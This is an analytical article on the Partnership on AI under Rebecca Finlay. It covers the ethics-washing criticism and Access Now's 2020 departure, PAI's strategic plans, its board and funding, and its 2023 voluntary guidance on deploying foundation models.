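# Rebecca Finlay and the Partnership on AI's change of strategy after 2021

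## The Partnership on AI before 2021 and why Access Now left

Rebecca Finlay is the chief executive of the Partnership on AI (PAI), a nonprofit that large technology companies founded in 2016 to work out good practice in AI with academics and outside groups. Since taking over in early 2021, Finlay has renewed PAI's strategic plan, made public policy an explicit aim and, in 2023, published guidance for developers of foundation models (AI models trained on broad data that serve as the base for many applications). Critics and defenders disagree about whether this work changes what companies do or mostly improves the reputations of the companies that fund it.

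### Founding, money and structure

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced PAI on 28 September 2016. Parloff (2016) reported in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* that each company took one seat on a ten-member board and left the rest to academics and nonprofits. The founders said that PAI "does not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies". Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, described PAI in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (2016) as a forum for open discussion that would also develop best practices on difficult ethical questions.

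PAI describes itself as multistakeholder, meaning that companies, civil society, academics and sometimes governments work out a result together. Civil society here means organisations that are neither government nor business, such as rights groups, charities and unions. PAI calls its member organisations Partners.

The founding companies pledged an undisclosed sum over several years, according to Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*. Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who co-chaired PAI, told Xconomy that it would be "fiercely independent". PAI's rules give it some independence. Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* names six original corporate funders (Apple had joined the first five) and explains that the bylaws require equal numbers of company and nonprofit directors. Companies' main contributions count as general operating support,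 so a donor cannot tie the money to a project. Directors approve the overall strategy but have no say over the findings of individual projects.

Those rules stop a company from directing its money towards one paper and away from another, but it can still exert pressure by threatening to stop paying altogether. Will Knight's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (Wired, 2020) estimates that each company paid a sum in the low to mid six figures, based on PAI's projected revenue of $8.1 million and its 23 for-profit members. The true average would be lower if foundations supplied part of the revenue. Either way, PAI depended on sums that were trivial for the companies.

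### What PAI did under Terah Lyons

Terah Lyons, who had worked on AI policy in the Obama White House, became PAI's first executive director in 2017. Several rights groups were joining by then. Associations Now's *Partnership AI welcomes new members including 14 nonprofits* (2017) listed the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and Human Rights Watch among the new members that May. Amnesty International was one of 21 new members that Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Taps Obama Administration Tech Adviser as Director* reported alongside Lyons's appointment.

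In *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*, Lyons (2018) told a congressional subcommittee that partners chose which working groups to join, and that each group had one co-chair from a company and one from a nonprofit. The first three groups covered the labour effects of automation, the fairness and transparency of AI systems, and AI in safety-critical settings. Lyons said PAI was "not a lobbying organization" but was meant to be a resource for policymakers. The testimony also set out the tenets that all members shared, one of which committed them to opposing AI that would violate international conventions or human rights.

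Results came slowly. Lyons told VentureBeat in 2019 that six fierce competitors had first needed to agree on a founding memorandum, and that PAI had "barely been operational for a year". In *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair*, Lyons and Horvitz list some of what PAI had produced by the time she left: a database of AI incidents, a project called ABOUT ML on documenting machine-learning systems, a framework for workers' wellbeing, and research on labels for manipulated media.

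PAI also took policy positions, despite what its founders had promised about lobbying. In April 2019 it published a report on risk assessment tools, the software that scores defendants to help US judges decide whom to detain before trial. PAI's *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019) recommended that policymakers either avoid the tools altogether for decisions to incarcerate or find ways to meet ten requirements, on matters such as biased data, user training and evaluation after deployment. PAI did not call for a ban. In the report's executive summary, it opposed detaining anyone automatically on a score without an individual hearing, but allowed that it "might be reasonable" to use scores to release more people automatically.

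The wording came out of a disagreement among the Partners. According to VentureBeat's *Partnership on AI*, some thought nobody could ever remove historical bias from the data, while others thought software could do better than biased judges. Peter Eckersley, who helped convene the drafting group at PAI, recalls on *Peter Eckersley's homepage* that its members agreed only on the requirements such systems would have to meet, and never on whether the systems could be appropriate.

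A year later PAI's staff went further. In March 2020 Attorney General William Barr told federal prisons to use a score called PATTERN when choosing which inmates to send home during the pandemic. Inmates scoring above "minimum" risk would not get priority. According to Partnership on AI's *Taking a Stand Against AI Misuse*, an earlier version had put 30% of white men and 7% of African American men in the minimum category. The staff's paper, *Why PATTERN Should Not Be Used*, objected that the tool's developers had built it to predict rearrest, largely for low-level offences, and had never tested it for early transfer to home confinement. The paper carried a notice that it did not reflect the views of any member organisation, and staff could evidently take a firmer line when they did not need the Partners to agree.

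In September 2019, PAI also published recommendations to governments on visas for AI researchers, quoting its director of policy, Lisa Dyer. So Finlay took over an organisation that was already involved in policy, having objected to a named government programme and employed a policy director well before 2021.

But PAI addressed all of this advice to governments and did not use it to ask the founding companies to stop selling anything. Facial recognition was the harder test, because Amazon and Microsoft sold it. PAI held workshops on the subject between September 2019 and January 2020, then published a useful primer, *Understanding Facial Recognition Systems* (2020). It explains that verification compares a face with one stored identity, while identification compares it with many. The software produces a similarity score, and people set the threshold above which a score counts as a match.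 Lowering the threshold produces more false matches but fewer misses. PAI included questions for policymakers to ask but declared policy recommendations "out of the scope of this paper".

### The charge of ethics washing

Ethics washing means using ethics work to look responsible and avoid binding rules. Rodrigo Ochigame made the most detailed first-hand case that PAI served this purpose in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, 2019). Ochigame had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in the group of Joichi Ito, who directed the MIT Media Lab, a PAI member.

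A legislature can leave a technology to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that cost companies little, or restrict or ban it. Ochigame argued that technology companies accept the first two and fight the third, and that talk of "ethical AI" keeps the debate on the options companies are comfortable with. Ochigame's example was PAI's work on bail. In November 2018 its staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement on a California bill that would end cash bail and expand the use of risk scores. Ochigame and three colleagues, whose research had led them to oppose the scores outright, thought the draft treated a question of justice as a technical fault that better data could fix. One colleague wrote that the presence of the ACLU (the American Civil Liberties Union) and MIT "practically ends up serving a legitimating function", and that no nonprofit had any power in PAI.

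Ito privately agreed with part of this, writing to an investor about PAI and bail algorithms, "They water down stuff we try to say". According to Ochigame, Ito and Suleyman also discussed in January 2019 how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing", though they maintained that their initial intentions had been better. Neither replied to The Intercept's requests for comment. The researchers urged Ito to quit PAI publicly and help form a rival alliance, but the Media Lab remained a member.

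This is better evidence than a complaint made in hindsight because it rests on emails from the time, some of them from a member's own director. It is less clear how weak the published bail report was. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group among the Partners, said in PAI's press release that no US jurisdiction known to Upturn came close to meeting the ten requirements, which in practice would have meant that none should be using the tools. Yet within days Arnold Ventures, a leading backer of such tools, agreed with PAI's principles in its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019) and continued to recommend validated risk assessments. If a backer could welcome the requirements, they left the technology in use, which was Ochigame's complaint.

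Ochigame also pointed out that PAI could make concessions on bail without hurting its major companies' business, because none of them sold pretrial tools, whereas all five founders had a stake in facial recognition. Two months later PAI published its facial recognition paper without recommendations. The lack of recommendations fits the theory, but it fits equally well with a membership too divided to recommend anything, and the published record does not show which explanation is right.

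Lyons had answered the general charge in the 2019 interview with VentureBeat, some months before Ochigame's article. Lyons said there was "definitely the risk" that people would see PAI as a fig leaf for industry, and that the work would have to speak for itself. Lyons also argued that behaviour changes at scale only when the people with the most power sit down with those who have the least. Companies could not veto work that made them look bad, Lyons said, and organisations that help to write a standard would feel compelled to follow it, which "provides a measure of accountability in and of itself". The argument depended heavily on this last claim because PAI could not enforce anything. Members could watch whether companies behaved as Lyons predicted.

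### Access Now's letter

Access Now, an international digital rights group, was a member of PAI for about a year. When it joined, it wrote that ethical principles "can only be a first step" and called for binding safeguards and accountability mechanisms. It announced its resignation on 13 October 2020 in a short, civil letter to PAI's leadership. The letter thanked PAI for "a good learning experience" and did not accuse it of ethics washing.

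Access Now's opening complaint was that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in PAI, but it gave no examples. VentureBeat reported that week that nonprofit, civic and rights groups made up more than half of PAI's 100-odd members. But a headcount is a poor measure of influence, and PAI rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its papers. Outsiders therefore had little evidence to check the complaint against. A year earlier, Lyons had conceded that without money and support, nonprofits "just really can't show up" in the way that large companies can, which is one reason to take the complaint seriously.

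Access Now then wrote that it had seen no sign of PAI changing how member companies thought, or of PAI getting them to consult civil society "on a systematic basis". Lyons replied through VentureBeat that PAI had run programmes for only two years, that changing industry practice takes time, and that the first effects were visible, but the examples were weak. Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a deepfake detection challenge that PAI oversaw, which shows that they cooperated on a research problem but does not show that either company changed how it treated the public. Lyons also cited companies' work on fairness and transparency but declined to name the companies. Amazon and Microsoft did suspend sales of facial recognition to US police that June. VentureBeat reported that decision in the context of the protests then taking place across the US and mentioned no role for PAI.

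The rest of the letter was about aims. Access Now supported human rights impact assessments and red lines, and rejected "an ethics, risk-based, or sandboxing approach" (sandboxing lets companies try out a technology under a regulator's supervision). A red line is a use of a technology that the law should ban whatever the safeguards. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a free-expression group and itself a Partner, gives the usual grounds for one, which are that the use breaches human rights standards or that its risks are too high for society to take and often fall hardest on marginalised groups. A body that publishes what companies and campaigners can both accept will rarely propose a red line. Access Now blamed "radically differing views between stakeholders" for papers it could not use.

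This disagreement became most serious over facial recognition. Access Now wanted a ban on it and on other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and concluded that PAI's papers "cannot match or be brought in line with" its position. Lyons did not dispute this, and said that PAI judged case by case where it could have the most effect and would not always be "in the best position to take a stance". That is a reasonable policy for a convenor, but it is hard to reconcile with the tenet on human rights, because Access Now held that mass biometric surveillance was the kind of AI that the members had promised to oppose. The tenets did not specify who would decide when a technology was of that kind.

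So Access Now made two claims. The first was that PAI had failed at its own task, because companies did not change and civil society lost ground. Evidence could refute that claim, and PAI could fix the problem by doing better. The second was that PAI's aims were incompatible with Access Now's. Even if every company had followed every PAI recommendation, Access Now would still not have had the ban it wanted on biometric surveillance. By June 2021 it was campaigning for that ban in a separate coalition, as Scoop's *Ban Biometric Surveillance* reported.

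A group can stay in PAI despite incompatible aims, however. The ACLU, Amnesty International and EFF all led or supported facial recognition bans while they were members. A campaigning group can treat PAI as one forum among several and campaign outside it. Whether that is worth the staff time depends on how much the member companies listen, and Access Now had concluded that they did not listen enough.

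### Other departures and the change of leadership

Baidu, which had joined as PAI's first Chinese member in 2018, left in 2020. In a comment excerpted from Wired by Slashdot, Lyons said the company had cited a weaker financial outlook and hoped to return in 2021. Observers pointed to tension between the United States and China, but Baidu did not give this as a reason and said it still supported PAI's aims.

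The Partner list in Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) does not include Baidu. It also omits Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and EFF, which were all members in October 2020. PAI gives no reasons there, and a group's absence does not show whether it resigned in protest, let its membership lapse or left because it lacked staff. An older, undated list on PAI's website omits Amnesty and Human Rights Watch, but also Facebook and Google, so a missing name is weak evidence that a group had left. Other critics are still on the latest list, including the ACLU, ARTICLE 19 and the MIT Media Lab, whose researchers had wanted to walk out in 2018.

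Lyons stepped down on 31 January 2021, citing a new opportunity and personal commitments, and Finlay became acting executive director. Access Now had therefore resigned before Finlay ran PAI. According to Partnership on AI's *Welcoming New PAI Board Members* (2020), Finlay, then a vice-president at the Canadian research institute CIFAR, had already joined the board in February 2020, a week after the facial recognition paper came out. Directors had no say over the content of such papers but shared responsibility for PAI's overall strategy. Finlay moved to change that strategy first, telling Partners in the opening letter of the *Partnership on AI 2020 Annual Report* that work to renew the strategic plan was already under way.

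## Finlay's 2021 plan and the case for keeping companies and critics in one body

### From CIFAR to chief executive

Finlay's previous job, at CIFAR, had already involved bringing different sectors together and working on public policy. In 2014 Finlay started a practice there that brought industry, civil society, healthcare and government together to put the institute's research to use, as Partnership on AI noted when Finlay joined its board. In 2017 Finlay launched CIFAR's AI & Society programme, which supported international working groups on the policy questions AI raises. Finlay also led CIFAR's dealings with governments and built some of its long-term funding partnerships.

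PAI's board made Finlay CEO on 26 October 2021. In *Rebecca Finlay named as CEO*, Horvitz told Partners that the directors had voted unanimously after an international search, and praised the strategic planning Finlay had led as acting executive director.

Finlay had opened that planning to Partners on 11 March, five months after Access Now resigned. In the letter *PAI Begins Strategic 5-Year Review and Requests Partner Input* (Finlay, 2021), she and Horvitz gave Partners two months to comment. They asked which questions about AI were becoming critical, what PAI could contribute, how it could support Partners' own priorities, and what new ways of working would bring in more varied voices. They did not mention Access Now, but they came close to conceding part of its complaint when they wrote that PAI had "work to do" to expose and "act to counter structural power differences" within its own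 community.

Finlay presented the finished plan to Partners that December. According to Partnership on AI's *Envisioning the Next 5 Years in AI*, she told them that building a multistakeholder community was more important than ever but "perhaps more challenging than when PAI first launched". Partners had said that PAI needed to "renew and redefine" its relationship with them.

### What PAI promised to answer for

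At the centre of the plan was a theory of change, an organisation's written account of how its activities are meant to produce the results it wants. Partnership on AI's *Our Process* lists three results by which PAI would measure its own success:

- important and timely convenings, which would include the people most at risk of harm from AI
- influential and accessible resources, tools and recommendations
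- regular public reports on progress in Partners' practice and in public policy

PAI expected these results to contribute to an inclusive international community of Partners, a better-informed public, "innovations in public policy by governments", and changes in practice by Partners and others.

In rough outline, Partners suggest topics, and PAI convenes people who know about them or stand to be harmed. Staff and Partners turn the discussion into recommendations, which Partners can pilot. PAI then promotes the recommendations to companies and governments, and measures and reports the results.

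PAI can hold meetings and publish papers by itself, but only governments can change laws and only companies can change how they release their products. So PAI took responsibility for what it controlled and promised only to contribute to the rest. That is a fair way for a small nonprofit to plan, but it means PAI could hold every meeting and publish every paper in its plan without any company changing anything.

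The public reports were the safeguard against this. If PAI tracked what each Partner did with its recommendations, outsiders could see whether companies had changed. Access Now had looked for such change and not found it. In December Finlay presented the reports under the heading of accountability. In its longer description of them, PAI used the milder phrase "case studies of progress and collective action", but a collection of successes cannot show how many Partners did nothing.

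PAI also published its criteria for choosing topics. A topic for a convening had to involve a consequential problem on which people might differ significantly, and had to require views from several sectors and the expertise of AI researchers or company technologists. For a workstream, a longer project that ends in recommendations, PAI had to have the capacity and data, something concrete to say in the public interest, and a gap in its portfolio that the project would fill. It also looked for commitment from Partners, such as funding, and some potential that they would adopt its recommendations.

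A convening on facial recognition would easily have met these criteria, but a workstream that might end in a call for a ban would have had difficulty, because the companies selling the software were unlikely to fund it or adopt its conclusion. The public-interest criterion favors such a workstream, and PAI did not specify how to weigh the criteria against each other. Still, campaigners could see from the criteria more clearly than before what kind of work PAI would be slow to take on.

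### How far the plan was a reset

PAI called the plan "renewed", which is fairly accurate. PAI had already advised governments under Lyons, and Partnership on AI's *About Us* still describes it, much as its founders did, as "not a trade group or advocacy organization". The 2021 plan went further than the founders by making it one of PAI's purposes to bring about new government policy. The promise to report publicly on Partners' conduct was a bigger departure, at least as written.

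The first year's work under the policy heading looked similar to what the organization had done before. Partnership on AI's *Creating Impact Through Community* (2021) lists responses to two US government requests for information, one on a national AI research resource and the other on a framework for managing AI risk. It also lists an agenda for making AI companies meet verifiable targets on jobs, and a paper on the risks of collecting demographic data to make algorithms fairer.

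The larger change came in 2022, when PAI hired Stephanie Ifayemi, who had led the British government's work on AI standards, as head of policy. The job was to design PAI's policy strategy, present its positions to governments and international organisations, and brief policymakers. A biography on the AI Standards Hub credits Ifayemi with founding PAI's "new policy department". PAI had an earlier director of policy, Lisa Dyer, but its 2021 tax filing does not list Dyer among the senior staff, so Ifayemi may have had little existing work to take over. In 2023 PAI added a policy steering committee and held its first policy forum.

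### Finlay's argument for convening

Finlay's case for keeping companies and their critics in one body starts from the fact that companies know things about AI that outsiders don't. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Sharing AI Mistakes*, a podcast interview from late 2024, she said that a lot of AI research was "now happening behind closed doors", without the journals and editorial scrutiny of some other sciences. Policymakers therefore need help to understand the technology and to judge where regulation would be useful. Sam Ransbotham, one of the hosts, illustrated the imbalance by comparing OpenAI's funding from Microsoft, close to $10 billion, with the entire 2023 budget of the US National Science Foundation, which was about the same.

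This is a good reason to want access to companies, but it is weaker evidence that PAI provides it, because a company still chooses what its staff share in meetings.

The case for including critics is that someone will define good practice whether or not they take part. Finlay wanted civil society and academics to have "a seat at the table in saying what 'good' looks like". Some critics accept the argument. Lori McGlinchey of the Ford Foundation, one of six directors the Partnership on AI (PAI) appointed in 2024, said that unconstrained technology development had replicated systemic harms "over and over again", and called PAI "a rare and important forum" for industry and civil society. Esha Bhandari of the ACLU, who joined at the same time, hoped to find "common ground". Access Now's experience suggests a limit to that hope, since the common ground on facial recognition was too small to be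 useful to it.

Ransbotham raised a harder objection, that the companies that join PAI are probably the ones that would behave well anyway, and asked Finlay how it reaches the rest. She replied that nothing PAI does "should stop appropriate regulation", that such regulation is a key part of holding companies to account, and that voluntary guidance is for organisations that want to act responsibly and need to know how. She thus conceded that guidance will not reach unwilling companies. Her answer also does not fully address Ochigame's charge that voluntary principles crowd out binding rules.

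Finlay had a better answer by September 2026, when several AI chief executives had just called for slower development. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), she and Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, called for common rules under which developers would release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds, publish their safety protocols, and have any later incidents monitored and reported. They also asked the UN to draw up a safety baseline from existing frameworks, including the OECD's AI principles, the G7's code of conduct and the commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024.

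On this account, voluntary practice comes before law because lawmakers can build on it. A baseline assembled from what companies have already accepted may require little more of them, though the demand for independent testing before release does go further. On the points that had divided PAI from Access Now, the article would ground the baseline in international human rights law, as Access Now might have wished, but it also proposes cross-border regulatory sandboxes, although Access Now had explicitly rejected a sandboxing approach.

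Finlay's remaining argument was about mistakes. Finlay told the podcast's hosts that a culture of safety depends on transparency and disclosure, and that companies say they "feel alone" as they weigh the risks of deploying AI. Finlay pointed to the AI incident database that PAI had helped to develop, and asked what disclosure like that in financial services would mean for very large models. Shervin Khodabandeh, the other host, thought more openness from the big companies would raise public trust, particularly if none of them had to go first alone. Helping companies disclose together is a plausible use for a body like PAI. But disclosure in finance works largely because the law requires it, so Finlay's comparison supports regulation at least as strongly as it supports convening.

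A workshop in July 2026 is the most practical example of the method. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes how PAI and the Windfall Trust brought 46 people from frontier AI companies, unions, civil society and international organisations to Washington, where they mapped two very different economic futures and worked backwards to steps worth taking in 2026 whichever one arrived. People can agree on such steps without first agreeing about the future, though the method favours proposals that nobody in the room strongly opposes.

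### Who holds power inside PAI

Finlay's argument works only if critics have influence once they join. They make up most of the membership. Partnership on AI's *Meeting the Moment*, the annual report for 2023, lists 119 Partners, of which 19 were industry, 26 academic and 74 civil society. Industry's share was about 16%, the same as in 2021, when PAI had 95 Partners. In 2021 PAI was also far from the aim of an international community, with 68 of its Partners in North America, one in Africa and none in South America.

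The 2023 report lists OpenAI among the 74 civil society Partners, presumably because a nonprofit controlled the company. The same list includes the foundation of a software trade association. Moving OpenAI to industry would barely change the totals, but few readers would guess that PAI's civil society count included the maker of ChatGPT. Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) names about 140 Partners without sorting them by sector, and in July 2026 PAI put the number at more than 150.

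The board looks very different from the membership. Of the 14 directors in the 2023 report, eight worked for large technology or AI companies: Amazon, Apple, DeepMind, IBM, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The board meets the bylaws' rule of equal numbers only if OpenAI's Brittany Smith counts as a nonprofit director, which makes it seven each. Smith had spoken at the December 2021 event as policy director of Data & Society, a research group. Alternatively, the nonprofit side may have been short of directors that year.

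The 2024 appointments brought the board to an even split between companies and other organizations, but only if OpenAI counts as a company. Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), its filing for 2024, lists 18 outside directors. Eight came from technology or AI companies, including OpenAI, and one came from the bank Capital One. The other nine came from universities, foundations, the ACLU, the BBC and other nonprofits.

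Large companies also keep their board seats when their directors leave. In 2020 PAI wrote of a "DeepMind seat" and an "Amazon seat". In August 2025 it replaced its DeepMind director with Helen King of Google DeepMind and its IBM director with Roslyn Docktor of IBM, while Christina Colclough, an advocate for workers' rights, replaced a law professor. PAI's review of the year mentions only King and Colclough as new directors, so it is less certain that IBM kept its seat.

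The board's leadership has moved away from the technology companies. Microsoft's Horvitz chaired the board until October 2023, when Partnership on AI (2023) named Apple's Jerremy Holland to succeed him. In 2026 Partnership on AI gave the chair to Jatin Aythora of the BBC, with vice-chairs from Capital One and the AI Equity Lab. The Capital One vice-chair, Prem Natarajan, once held the Amazon seat.

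Companies also have influence through funding. PAI's income in 2025 was 53% corporate and 47% philanthropic. The philanthropic part includes general support from the MacArthur Foundation, which gave $750,000 over three years from 2022. In May 2026 PAI announced another $500,000 from Humanity AI, a pooled philanthropic fund (Partnership on AI, 2026). Tax filings do not separate companies from foundations, but they indicate how much PAI depends on large donors. PAI received $33.3 million in contributions between 2020 and 2024. Some donors gave more than roughly $700,000 each over those five years, and the amounts above that level totaled $15.0 million. These donors therefore supplied at least 45% of all contributions.

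Losing a large donor would also have strained PAI's finances in Finlay's first years. The figures below come from PAI's filings, which ProPublica compiles in *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*.

| Year | Revenue | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $7.7m | −$0.8m | $12.0m |
| 2021 | $6.0m | −$2.5m | $9.6m |
| 2022 | $6.6m | −$1.4m | $8.1m |
| 2023 | $6.5m | −$1.5m | $6.6m |
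| 2024 | $9.0m | +$0.7m | $7.2m |

PAI spent nearly half its reserves in three years, then recovered somewhat in 2024. If a company had left during that period, PAI would have lost that company's funding. Losing a rights group would have removed some of PAI's credibility, which also matters, but PAI can replace a rights group more easily than a company like Microsoft.

None of this proves that companies steered the work, but half or more of the directors who approved PAI's strategy worked for companies. PAI took some steps to address the power differences that Finlay had acknowledged. It appointed a head of inclusive research and design in November 2021, and in October 2025 it launched an expert council to support its "excellence and independence", though the council can only advise. Paying nonprofits to take part would address the shortage of money that Lyons had described, and Finlay and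 Bogantes Zamora asked the UN to set up a trust fund for this purpose. In its filing for 2024, PAI reported no grants to other organisations, so any help it gave to poorer Partners took another form.

### The plan for 2027 to 2031

PAI adopted its next strategic plan in 2026 and promised to publish it in full that August. No post in PAI's blog list up to 1 September announces it, so the main guide to the plan is the summary in PAI's *Progress Through Partnership*. The plan centres on "trust in the AI value chain" and focuses particularly on human connection, well-being and shared prosperity. It also sets five priorities, which the summary does not list.

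Much of the new strategy continues the 2021 plan. PAI still means to change practice through its Partners, and it keeps its vision of a more just, equitable and prosperous world. The new theory of change runs from "Discovery and Guidance" through "Scale and Impact". The summary no longer lists government policy or an informed public as separate outcomes. PAI has not given up policy work, and the full plan may restore both outcomes, but the explicit policy aim of 2021 is less prominent in the published wording.

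Partnership on AI's newest subject is human connection. It promises guidance in *AI & Human Connection* on how companies should and should not design interactive AI systems, with a first version in late 2026 and a final one in 2027. The emphasis on trust also suits companies that buy AI, which PAI has been courting with a committee on enterprise use and new Partners such as JPMorganChase and Mastercard. Partnership on AI's *Building Trust and Defining the Future at PAI’s 2025 Partner Forum* (2025) cited falling public trust alongside a finding that 95% of companies investing in AI pilots saw no return. Trust in this sense is partly a commercial problem, which a company can solve by making its product safer or by persuading people that it is already safe. PAI will need to show which of the two it is helping companies do.

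PAI's answer is to collect evidence. "The responsible AI field does not lack principles," Finlay said in July 2026. "What it lacks is proof". A new Global AI Progress Hub, which PAI expects to open to the public in spring 2027, will invite organisations to record their actions, progress and results. An annual report will then assess whether those actions produce real-world results.

The assessment adds a method to the progress reports of the 2021 plan. A working group that includes people from outside PAI will guide it, which is better than PAI picking its own case studies. But organisations will choose whether to take part and will supply their own entries, so a company with an embarrassing record can stay out. Partners are also helping to pay for the work, and they may include the companies being assessed.

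## What the 2023 guidance asks of foundation-model developers

Access Now complained that PAI had produced some papers it could not use, and blamed the Partners' differing views. Ochigame noted that PAI had made its concessions on a product its big companies did not sell. PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment (the Model Deployment Guidance) is a good test of both complaints because it covers products that several of the largest Partners sell, and their staff helped to write it.

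### How PAI wrote it

PAI formed a steering committee on AI safety in late 2022, with members from the ACLU, Anthropic, DeepMind, IBM, Meta and several research institutes. In April 2023 it announced, in *PAI Is Collaboratively Developing Shared Protocols for Large-Scale AI Model Safety*, that it would draw up common rules for releasing large models. It argued that voluntary norms were worth considering because nobody yet knew the technology's full effects. IBM co-hosted a workshop that month, and a working group met through the summer.

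The web version of *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* names the working group's 15 members. Eight, a majority, worked for companies: Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two were PAI staff, and the other five came from research and policy institutes such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. None came from a rights group or a union, although the ACLU sat on the steering committee. More than 40 institutions took part in some way.

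PAI released the guidance in London on 24 October 2023, a week before the British government's AI Safety Summit, and took public comments until 15 January 2024. The announcement included eight messages of support, all from people with a role at PAI (Partnership on AI, 2023). Five sat on its board, and Horvitz had chaired it until that month. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI had been in the working group, and the ACLU's Esha Bhandari was on the steering committee.

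Only the message from Bhandari, the ACLU's representative, included a reservation. Bhandari began by saying that "we urgently need updated regulation of the documented harms caused by automated systems", and then called the guidance a critical contribution to public discussion. Bhandari valued it for covering the stage before a model has a particular use that would clearly trigger regulation. Bhandari thus supported the guidance as an addition to law, which is also how PAI presents it.

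### How a developer uses it

The guidance is for "model providers", the organisations that train foundation models. On PAI's website a provider first picks one of three capability levels:

- specialised narrow-purpose models, which do one well-defined task and have a lower potential for harm, such as music generators
- advanced narrow and general-purpose models, such as chatbots, voice cloning, coding assistants and some scientific models
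- "paradigm-shifting or frontier" models, which are general-purpose and go significantly beyond the current state of the art

If a model does not fit one level, the provider should choose the higher one, then pick one of four release types. Open access means publishing at least the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run or alter it. Restricted access means offering the model only through an interface that the provider controls. Closed development keeps the model inside the organisation apart from limited outside testing. A research release shares a model to demonstrate an idea, and the model would need much more work before anyone could sell it.

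The website then returns a selection from 22 guidelines. Five concern research and development, six the period before release, four the period after it, and seven the model's effects on society. PAI lists baseline practices, the "suggested minimum", and recommended practices that go further for most of them. PAI encourages providers to revisit the relevant guidelines "as needed" after a significant update, such as adding video to a text-only model.

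PAI gave GPT-4, Claude, ChatGPT, Bard and Llama as examples of the middle level. For the frontier level it named no products, only "extremely large multimodal models". So when the guidance came out, its strictest list applied mainly to models that did not exist yet. It makes sense to agree on rules before anyone has a product to defend, but it also meant that the companies could accept the strictest list without changing anything they were then selling.

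### A music generator and a frontier model

The guidance gives 10 guidelines to a company that publishes the weights of a music generator, and all 22 to a company that offers a frontier model through a restricted interface.

The two lists have several practices in common. Both companies should test their models internally, look for new risks, and set up a process for deciding when not to release a model. Both should publish a "key ingredient list", which can include the computing power, architecture and training data behind the model. Both should also pay the workers who label data and check outputs more than the local living wage, or hire contractors that do. PAI notes that this last practice may not be feasible for open datasets.

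The frontier company has 12 further guidelines to follow.

| Stage | Guidelines added for the frontier model |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Start small and test at each step; write a "pre-systems card" setting out the testing plans before research begins |
| Before release | Let outside researchers evaluate the model; have insiders and outsiders attack it to find its faults (red-teaming) |
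| After release | Report safety incidents; set criteria for restricting, suspending or retiring the model; help develop standards for transparency reports |
| Society | Support third-party inspection; assess human rights impacts; measure environmental costs; disclose synthetic content; disclose severe risks to jobs |

Some practices that are recommended for the music company are also baseline for the frontier company. These include telling other developers how to build safely on the model and banning harmful uses in a licence or terms of use. The music company is advised to consider light monitoring of user feedback, whereas the frontier company is expected to monitor its model continuously. Reviews by people from several disciplines are a baseline practice for the frontier company in every case, but for the music company only where sensitive uses are involved.

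However, the frontier company has more freedom on transparency. It can leave items off its ingredient list where publishing them "carries sufficient risk of harm", an exception the music company does not get. There are good reasons to keep some details of a dangerous model secret, but the company making the model decides when the exception applies.

The frontier list does meet one of Access Now's demands, since PAI made human rights impact assessments a baseline practice before release.

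### How far it binds anyone

Outsiders can check the practices that are publicly visible. They can see whether a company has published an ingredient list, its evaluation results, its terms of use, a channel for complaints and anything on its environmental impact.

Companies can follow much of the rest of the guidance without making their work public. The living wage is probably the most exact standard, but PAI does not ask companies to publish what they pay. It describes the pre-systems card as a way to disclose testing plans, but the baseline is only to write the card and submit it to regulators "where required". Showing the card to independent experts and publishing the results of human rights work are recommended practices. For risks to jobs, the company consults experts and the affected communities, then sets the threshold above which a risk is severe enough to disclose.

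Other practices depend on words that a company can interpret for itself. For example, outside evaluators should get "sufficient" access and time, so a company that gave them two days could say it had complied. PAI acknowledges that baseline practices for disclosure and incident reporting "are still emerging", and that reliable third-party auditing remains an unsolved problem.

The guidance does not prohibit any model or any use of one. Each provider writes its own rules on when to withhold a model. The only bans are those that providers should impose on their customers, so the guidance does not include the red lines Access Now demanded.

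The Model Deployment Guidance has no signatories, reporting duty or penalty, whereas organisations formally join PAI's Synthetic Media Framework, which sets out practices for AI-generated images, audio and video. PAI also warns that the guidance does not represent the views of the contributors or their organisations. A company could therefore help to write a baseline practice without saying that it would follow it.

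In the October 2023 version of *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, PAI promised a group that would apply the guidance in practice and produce yearly case examples or analysis "via a public reporting process". In August 2026, the newest entry on PAI's list of the project's publications was from November 2024. None of the titles listed after the release announces such a case.

The critics' prediction was therefore more accurate about the guidance's force than about its content. A working group with a company majority agreed that outsiders should test frontier models before release and that independent parties should audit them. These are substantial requests, but they were easy to agree to because no company had to promise anything.

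### Advice against opening frontier models

PAI advises a provider that selects "frontier" and "open access" to "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access", instead of giving it a list of practices. This is the closest PAI comes in the guidance to telling a company not to do something. PAI adds that open release may become viable over time "if adequate safeguards are demonstrated".

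PAI gave this advice even though Meta, which released its Llama models openly, was in the working group. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president for AI research and a vice-chair of PAI's board, praised the guidance for its treatment of "an open approach". But Llama was on the middle level, so the advice did not apply to Meta's existing models. PAI did not specify who would judge whether the safeguards were adequate. The guidance also offered no baseline practices for a company that released a frontier model openly anyway, although the weights could never be recalled.

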